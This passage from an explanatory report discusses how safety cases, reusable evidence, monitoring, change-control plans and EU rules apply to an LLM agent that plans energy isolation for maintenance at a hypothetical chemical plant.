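| Must be repeated | Engineers' catch rate | B has different engineers and a different workload |
| Must be repeated | Hazard analysis | B has its own substances, equipment and modifications |

Most of the items that transfer outright concern conventional software around the model, so they are little help in estimating how often the agent will be wrong at plant B.

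### Where a general model doesn't fit

Engineers already build general-purpose models into safety-critical systems, such as clinical assistants and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) argue that the development of these models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which are tied to a specific context. They set out questions for engineers who use closed-source models, covering the model's development (upstream) and its use (downstream). They build on the BIG argument, a balanced, integrated and grounded approach to safety cases by Habli and colleagues. The paper appraises existing methods and open problems but does not offer a tested procedure.

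*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) suggests putting claims about the general model in a separate part of the safety case. These claims, such as which dangerous capabilities the model has and how well its guardrails work, would be supported by tests and deliberate attempts to make it fail. Another part would cover models trained for a specific purpose, such as spotting pedestrians. This division is sensible, but a supplier's test of whether its model helps people make weapons provides almost no evidence about whether the model will notice a missing valve.

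A general model also lacks the complete specification that the industrial methods rely on. Aviation engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Nobody can do this for the billions of numbers inside an LLM, or list in advance how the model should respond to every possible drawing. The plant can specify what makes an isolation plan correct, but that specification covers only the model's output, and no supplier guarantees that its model will meet it.

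The model's unneeded abilities are also a problem. The harness can stop the agent from sending emails or opening live valves, just as a carmaker can block unused functions. But it can't switch off the model's ability to make up a plausible valve number, because the model uses much the same ability to write a correct plan.

Access to evidence is partly a commercial problem. The FAA requires the developer's data to be available to the certification authority, whatever the companies have agreed about trade secrets. Developers can put source code in escrow, where a customer can consult it under agreed rules without receiving a copy. A model supplier could let an assessor inspect training records and internal test results in the same way. This would help the assessor check the supplier's claims, but it wouldn't provide the missing specification.

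Under the FAA's guidance, several projects can share reuse credit only if they all use the same configuration of the component. A score from the same model with a different harness would not qualify, nor would a score from a hosted model that the supplier can update without notice. The plant would have to treat the frozen model and harness together as the component, and do without the supplier's improvements until somebody had assessed them.

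### Updating a learned component

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) consider a machine-learned component that is already in service and needs retraining. Under current practice, its developers would have to repeat the whole safety assessment, because even a small change in the training data can have unpredictable effects. Picardi and colleagues propose a three-stage process intended to let developers repeat only the parts that the change affects.

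In the first stage, developers write the safety case, search it for assumptions that could stop being true in service, and build a monitor for each one. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier is 87% accurate and meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours, so it gets one wrong about every 77 hours. If it starts to meet them twice as often, it will make twice as many mistakes, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. A monitor that counts the objects could detect the increase. Other monitors can use outside information. If a car on a British motorway reports a 30 mph sign, its GPS position suggests that it has misread something.

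An alarm starts the second stage, in which people decide whether the safety case still holds. They may solve the problem by restricting where the system operates. If they retrain the component instead, they choose a method that limits the new assessment work. For example, they might retrain only a few layers of a neural network so that they could keep the existing evidence about the old data and the unchanged layers. In the third stage, developers carry out the plan and update the safety case and the monitors.

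The paper has no case study, and Picardi and colleagues say they don't yet have a strategy for partially assuring models that learn incrementally. Even if some layers stay fixed, a change in another layer can alter any of the network's answers. Old records of how carefully people labelled the data would still be useful after retraining, but old test results would not show how the new network performs. If the LLM comes from an outside supplier, the plant may not even know which parts have changed.

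The monitors are easier to apply to the isolation agent. Plant A's record assumes that degraded jobs, such as those with a missing document, make up 0.5% of jobs, or about 10 a year. An alarm set to go off at four degraded jobs in a month would do so by chance in about 1 month in 100. It would almost certainly detect a rise to plant B's 10% within the first month, but would take nearly a year on average to detect a doubling to 1%. Staff would also have to recognise the degraded jobs, and a pipe missing from a drawing would not set off the alarm.

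### The parts that do fit

The tools, limits and interfaces around the model are much closer to what older industries reuse. The limiter has definite inputs and outputs, as do the software that controls which tools the agent can call and the program that converts drawings into networks of pipes. Engineers can specify these components, test them at their limits and keep them the same when the model changes.

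Preparing evidence for reuse takes more work at first, as the FAA warns, but it can soon save time. Suppose that analysing the limiter takes 400 hours, documenting it for reuse takes another 200, and checking its assumptions takes 100 at each plant, whether or not the analysis is shared. Two plants would spend 1,000 hours in total on separate analyses, or 800 if they shared one. For ten plants, the totals would be 5,000 and 1,600.

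How much this helps depends on how many of the model's errors the reusable parts can stop. If the limiter can detect every dangerous omission on a verified drawing, the plant needs much less evidence about the model. But if the agent misreads the work order and isolates the wrong pump, the limiter may approve the plan because it is correct for that pump. The harness would then need another check, such as asking the mechanic to scan a tag on the pump, which would add the assumption that the tags are correct.

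### One certification scheme for every industry?

In July 2026, Al-Refai and colleagues proposed a common framework for agents in critical industries, including graded levels of autonomy tied to the consequences of failure. They compare these levels to those used in aviation and cars, which they say let engineers and regulators understand a certificate from another product line. The framework would compare industries on factors including failure severity, the time available to respond, human oversight, and whether formal limits exist.

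Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed published work on power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and found similar designs in all four. Typically, an LLM interprets the request and plans the work, while conventional software does the calculations or blocks unsafe actions. The most credible systems also had limited authority. Four unrelated engineering communities arrived at limited authority independently, which the researchers consider their strongest evidence that unrestricted agents aren't currently viable in critical infrastructure.

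That is good evidence that engineers in different fields find these designs useful. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with other designs, because it shows what developers chose to build rather than how often each design fails. The four communities also may not be fully independent, since their developers can draw on the same models and published agent designs.

The survey is more convincing about how little evidence exists today. Al-Refai and colleagues rate 14 works on power systems, some of them reviews or roadmaps, and give only one a strong rating for safety. They also point out that test results for an agent that manages a power grid and an agent that plans drone flights have no common unit of evidence. If developers in every industry reported the rate and severity of unsafe actions and how often people overrode the agent, buyers could at least compare agents on the same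 measures.

But the survey doesn't report a trial of the certification scheme, and its case rests largely on the comparison with older industries. The sources it cites for that comparison cover general functional safety, vehicle safety and vehicle cybersecurity, but none is an aviation standard. Aviation practice is also more cautious than the comparison suggests. The FAA's acceptance letter states that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other, and Fenn's example of American military aircraft shows that even a whole certified product may need more evidence in another country.

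A shared grade could still be useful if it came with a list of assumptions, as a car part's safety level does. Without that list, it could mislead. Suppose a grid agent and the isolation agent earn the same grade for getting fewer than 1 plan in 1,000 wrong. The grid operator may be able to check each plan with an accurate simulation of the network before acting on it. Plant B can't do that while pipes are missing from its drawings, so its mechanics would be at greater risk despite the identical grade.

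## How is a safety case for an agent built and kept valid as the system changes?

Plant B could reuse some of plant A's test results and add its own, but its safety case must also include an explanation of why the combined results show that the agent is safe enough at B. Somebody has to revise that explanation whenever the model, the plant or the way people use the agent changes.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

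*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of dividing a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the agent gets at most 1% of plans wrong". The evidence might be a trial in which it got 300 plans right. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, in this case because the 300 jobs resembled future jobs and the judges would have recognised a wrong plan. Every claim also needs a stated operating context.

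A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. For example, if the judges checked the 300 plans against the same incomplete drawings that the agent used, they could have missed the same pipes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends assuming that a system is unsafe until the arguments show otherwise, so an unanswered defeater counts against the agent.

The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework in which evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. The plant would make the same mistake if it attached a trial report to its claim without explaining how the report supports it.

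### A fragment for plant B

Suppose staff at the invented plant B have checked half of its drawings against the actual pipes, so about 1,000 of its 2,000 jobs a year now qualify for the agent. Every plan will need an engineer's approval. The top claim is that, with 95% confidence, at most 1 in 1,000 of the agent's plans will leave a source of hazardous energy open and still be approved.

The top claim applies to version 3 of the agent in its present harness, for planned pump maintenance at plant B, when the documents are complete and staff have verified the drawings within the past year. Four sub-claims support the top claim.

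| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The plant has identified the ways in which a plan can leave energy behind the joint | A hazard analysis by B's engineers and mechanics, checked against near-miss reports |
| Limits | The harness refuses jobs outside the context, and the agent gets at most 1% of the others wrong | Tests of the refusal code, and 300 plans in a silent trial with no errors when judges compared them with the actual pipes |
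| Human review | Engineers catch at least 90% of the agent's wrong plans | Engineers caught all 29 seeded plans, which copied mistakes the agent had made in a sandbox |
| Monitoring | The plant stops using the agent if an assumption no longer holds | Drills with an unverified drawing and an unapproved model version |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from multiplying 1% by 10%. If the top claim were false, either the agent would be wrong more than 1% of the time or the engineers would miss more than 10% of its errors. In either case, the chance of seeing no failures in both tests would be less than 5%.

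That 95% accounts only for sampling error. The hazards row has no probability, and assigning one would be hard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably calculate the probability that a whole safety case is right. The plant should therefore state the 95% as a property of the tests and describe its remaining doubts in words.

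### Two defeaters

The first defeater is that the agent and the engineer use the same drawing, which may lack a pipe added since staff last verified it. The silent trial allows for up to 1% of plans to be wrong, and all of those errors could come from pipes missing from the drawing. The 29 seeded plans left out valves that were on the drawing, so they don't show whether engineers can catch a missing pipe. If they can't, the evidence supports a failure rate no better than 1 in 100.

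The plant can address this by having a technician walk the line and photograph every connection before the engineer approves a plan. It then tests the engineers with another 29 seeded plans, each with a pipe that is missing from the drawing but visible in the photographs. If they catch all of them, the evidence again supports the figure of 1 in 1,000, provided the technicians photograph real lines as carefully as they did in the test.

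The second defeater is that the tests contained many more wrong plans than real work does. With 58 seeded plans among 300 real ones, about one in six was faulty, so the engineers may catch a smaller share of faulty plans in normal use. Continued seeding at one faulty plan for every 50 real ones would give only 20 results a year.

Suppose the plant raises an alarm when engineers miss at least two of the five seeded plans in a three-month period. The alarm would go off 81% of the time if their catch rate had fallen to 50%, and 8% of the time if it were still 90%. It would go off only 26% of the time if the rate had fallen to 80%, although that fall could double the number of dangerous plans reaching the crew. The alarm therefore only partly resolves this defeater, which is a reason to keep the crew's own test as a further safeguard.

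### What the AI frameworks add

The fragment is mostly an argument about the system around the model. The BIG argument by Habli and colleagues connects this kind of argument to three others, which cover ethics, any model trained for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model. Under "balanced", they include trade-offs between safety and other values, and ask whether the people affected accept those trade-offs. At plant B, those people include the mechanics, so the company would have to explain the arrangement to them or their representatives.

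"Integrated" means that technical and social claims have to connect. In one of their examples, software that recommends treatment for sepsis could suggest a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. The safety case links this danger to how developers penalise the model for such advice in training. "Grounded" means tying AI tests to established safety practice, such as hazard analysis. A test of how well the agent handles typos belongs in the plant's case only if somebody explains which dangerous plan a typo could cause.

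Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates and four patterns for common problems with AI. One pattern sets risk thresholds, and two others cover continual updates and capabilities that developers discover only by testing. The fourth compares a system with what it replaces when there is no agreed set of right answers. The plant could use this fourth pattern to argue that the agent is no worse than its human planners, but if those planners get 1% of plans wrong, this would be a weak argument for removing the engineer who checks the plans.

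The case study for the templates is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it doesn't show how well the templates work where a mistake can injure somebody.

### Do safety cases work?

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. According to Habli and colleagues, the offshore oil and rail industries followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s. Regulators set goals and left companies to show how they would meet them, because fixed rules could lag behind the technology.

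Yet Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They reply that such evidence is hard to produce and that practitioners mostly consider the method effective. The difficulty is a fair explanation for the lack of data, but practitioners' approval is weak evidence because many of them have built their careers on the method. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, also concede that people adopt them because they look sensible, not because the evidence is conclusive. The plant therefore shouldn't treat the existence of a safety case as another safeguard.

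A safety case can also become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues note that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted this danger.

Feakins and colleagues see a similar risk in safety cases for the most advanced AI models. They think most of this work argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they passed their tests. The plant can't influence how the supplier trained its model, but it can start the safety case before it designs the harness and procedures. The line walk is one safeguard that is easier to include at that stage.

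Some AI safety researchers object to safety cases. Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that writing safety cases makes them reason worse. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could stop testing after producing one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires people to collect evidence about risks throughout a system's life. This answers the objections in principle, but a company under commercial pressure may still start from the conclusion it wants and write the case to support it. Plant B could reduce that risk by paying an outside engineer to look for defeaters and publishing the ones that remain.

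Bloomfield and Rushby support safety cases but think AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques or fail to communicate its claims. In particular, they warn against drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. An analysis of the isolation agent alone would leave out mislabelled valves, which could cause a crew with a perfect plan to close the wrong one. They also consider hazard analysis and checking safety requirements among the hardest and most failure-prone steps. In plant B's fragment, both belong to the hazards row, the part without a number.

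People can also now generate a plausible safety case without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers show they can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the case. For example, an assessor could ask plant B's manager what would happen to the top claim if technicians stopped walking the lines. A manager who understood the first defeater would answer that the evidence would then support only 1 in 100.

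Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company that used an AI coding agent. They designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. They also found that developers of frontier models don't currently supply safety cases for their models that customers could build on, so plant B would have to rely mainly on its own tests.

### Which claims fall after a change

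Traditional safety cases usually cover a system that stays the same between formal revisions. An agent's supplier may update the model without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out, and the plant may reword an instruction at any time. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends tracking changes in assumptions and in the authority people have given the agent, along with any event that invalidates part of the argument.

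The table shows the effect of five kinds of change on plant B's fragment.

| What changes | What loses its support | What still stands | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's error rate and the engineers' catch rate | Refusal rules in ordinary code, and most of the hazard analysis | Plans of every kind, then seeded plans that copy the new model's mistakes |
| Instructions | The same claims, unless the harness uses the new wording only for certain jobs | The same parts as for a new model | All kinds of job, or the affected jobs and a sample of the rest |
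| Tools, such as the drawing reader | The error rate on jobs that use the tool, and any limit that depends on its output | Results for jobs that don't use it | The tool's own failures, and plans that depend on it |
| Procedures, such as dropping the line walk | The engineers' catch rate and part of the hazard analysis | The agent's error rate before review, if its inputs stay the same | Seeded plans under the new procedure |
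| Case mix | The overall error rate | The rate for each kind of job, if the plant measured it | Any new kind of job, after reweighting the old results |

A new model can affect the catch rate because it may make different mistakes. If the old model left out valves and the new one gives a correct valve list for the wrong pump, the engineers' record of catching missing valves is a poor guide to whether they would catch the new mistake.

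Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes software that records which safety claims depend on which test results. Each result carries a digital fingerprint of the exact component tested and a record of the test conditions. The software blocks any release that doesn't meet the safety policy. Zhao has built a prototype and tried it on a system that retrieves documents for a language model.

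The fingerprint is good at detecting a replaced file, but it can't detect a new pipe. The rules for combining results also need care. In one example, Zhao combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 by keeping the lower score. This would be too optimistic for parts that all have to work, such as a drawing reader and a planner, because their failures add up.

### Testing only the plans that change

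Repeating the 300-plan trial after every update would take nearly four months at plant B. The plant can save some of that work by running the old and new versions on the same archived jobs and comparing the valves and breakers each version lists. Judges then check only the jobs where the lists differ.

The new version can be wrong either on a plan that matches the old version's or on one that differs, so:

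new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of jobs with a different and wrong plan

Suppose the versions produce different lists for 40 of 1,000 archived jobs, and all 40 new lists are right. The last term is then at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the judges have checked 40 plans instead of 1,000. But if the old version's limit was 1%, the new version's limit is 1.3%, which is too high for the top claim. To leave room for the update, the plant would have needed about 430 clean plans for the old version, which would have lowered its limit to 0.7%.

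Each update adds to the limit, so the plant will eventually need a new trial. The archived jobs are also useful only while they resemble the plant's current work.

### Withdrawing permission

Monitoring should show when the safety case no longer holds. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, distinguish safety performance indicators from ordinary performance measures. An ordinary measure for a camera system might be the share of people it detects. A safety performance indicator checks a particular claim in the safety case, for example by raising an alarm when the system misses a person in five frames in a row.

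For the isolation agent, each indicator should be linked to a sub-claim and an action the plant has agreed in advance. If a line walk finds a pipe that isn't on a verified drawing, the harness can reject all jobs on that unit until staff have checked its other drawings. If engineers miss too many seeded plans, human planners can take over until the plant finds out why. If the model's version number changes, the harness can immediately stop issuing plans.

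Some changes don't come with a new version number. Suppose the plant reruns 50 old jobs each week, all of which the approved version got right. If an unannounced update makes the agent get 5% of plans wrong, the weekly check has a 92% chance of finding an error. If the agent gets 2% wrong, the chance is 64%, so the problem could go undetected for several weeks.

Stopping the agent doesn't withdraw plans it has already written. Barrett and colleagues list three timing problems for their robotics company: the delay between detection and response, the growth of AI capabilities while a claim is in force, and unsafe code in robots that customers have already bought. Plant B writes about 20 qualifying plans a week with the agent, so a faulty version could write up to about 20 before the next weekly check. The plant needs to record which version wrote each certificate and be able to stop jobs that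 rely on certificates from a faulty version.

Permission can also expire when no alarm has gone off. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for the improvements they expect over one year in how people use the model, and require a new case once improvements exceed that allowance. Plant B's case has a simpler time limit, covering only drawings that staff have verified within the past year.

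### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave it explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each change, and what results each change must achieve. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control those risks.

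The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans, and the FDA has authorised a plan to retrain it on images from more makes of scanner. Under the plan, the company can release the retrained version without another submission, but only if it passes the agreed tests. A change that would take the device outside its intended use, such as detecting tumours as well, doesn't belong in the plan.

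Plant B could write a similar plan for new releases of the agent's drawing reader. The protocol might require a comparison on 1,000 archived jobs, a test with damaged scans and a month of silent running. The impact assessment should also cover the limiter if it uses the same reader.

The advantage is that the plant sets the pass marks before anyone has seen the results or become impatient for the update. The method is a poor fit for a new general-purpose model because the plant can't describe in advance how it will differ. It also doesn't work if the supplier changes a hosted model without telling the plant, because nobody can run the tests before the change takes effect.

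### What EU law will require, and when

In July 2026, the European Union postponed its main rules for high-risk AI and changed how they apply to machinery. The dates below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), except the Machinery Regulation's date, which comes from EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current directive |
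| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | Additional AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. Providers must also monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so providers still have to justify the level of safety they consider sufficient.

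For machinery, the European Commission has to write the relevant AI Act requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, expects this to spare manufacturers a separate assessment under each law. Locherer and colleagues describe a combined procedure under both laws, but they wrote before this change.

From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Locherer and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that the manufacturer has frozen. They also report that these bodies don't yet have an accepted, systematic way to assess AI, and propose using a safety case to do so.

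Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date generally doesn't have to meet the new duties until its design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing old systems all at once, but it could encourage suppliers to put off safety improvements.

The isolation agent may fall outside most of these rules. It writes plans for people and isn't part of a machine, so the Machinery Regulation probably doesn't cover it. The AI Act's high-risk list includes safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity, but not those used in chemical production in general. From December 2027, the same agent could therefore be classed as high-risk at a power station but not at plant B.

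A supplier might also describe the agent as a tool for saving planners' time, since under the amended Act, systems intended only for efficiency or user assistance don't perform a safety function. But the Act also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people, so the supplier's description shouldn't decide whether the agent is one. Even if plant B's agent is exempt from the high-risk duties, the company still has an ordinary legal duty to protect its workers.
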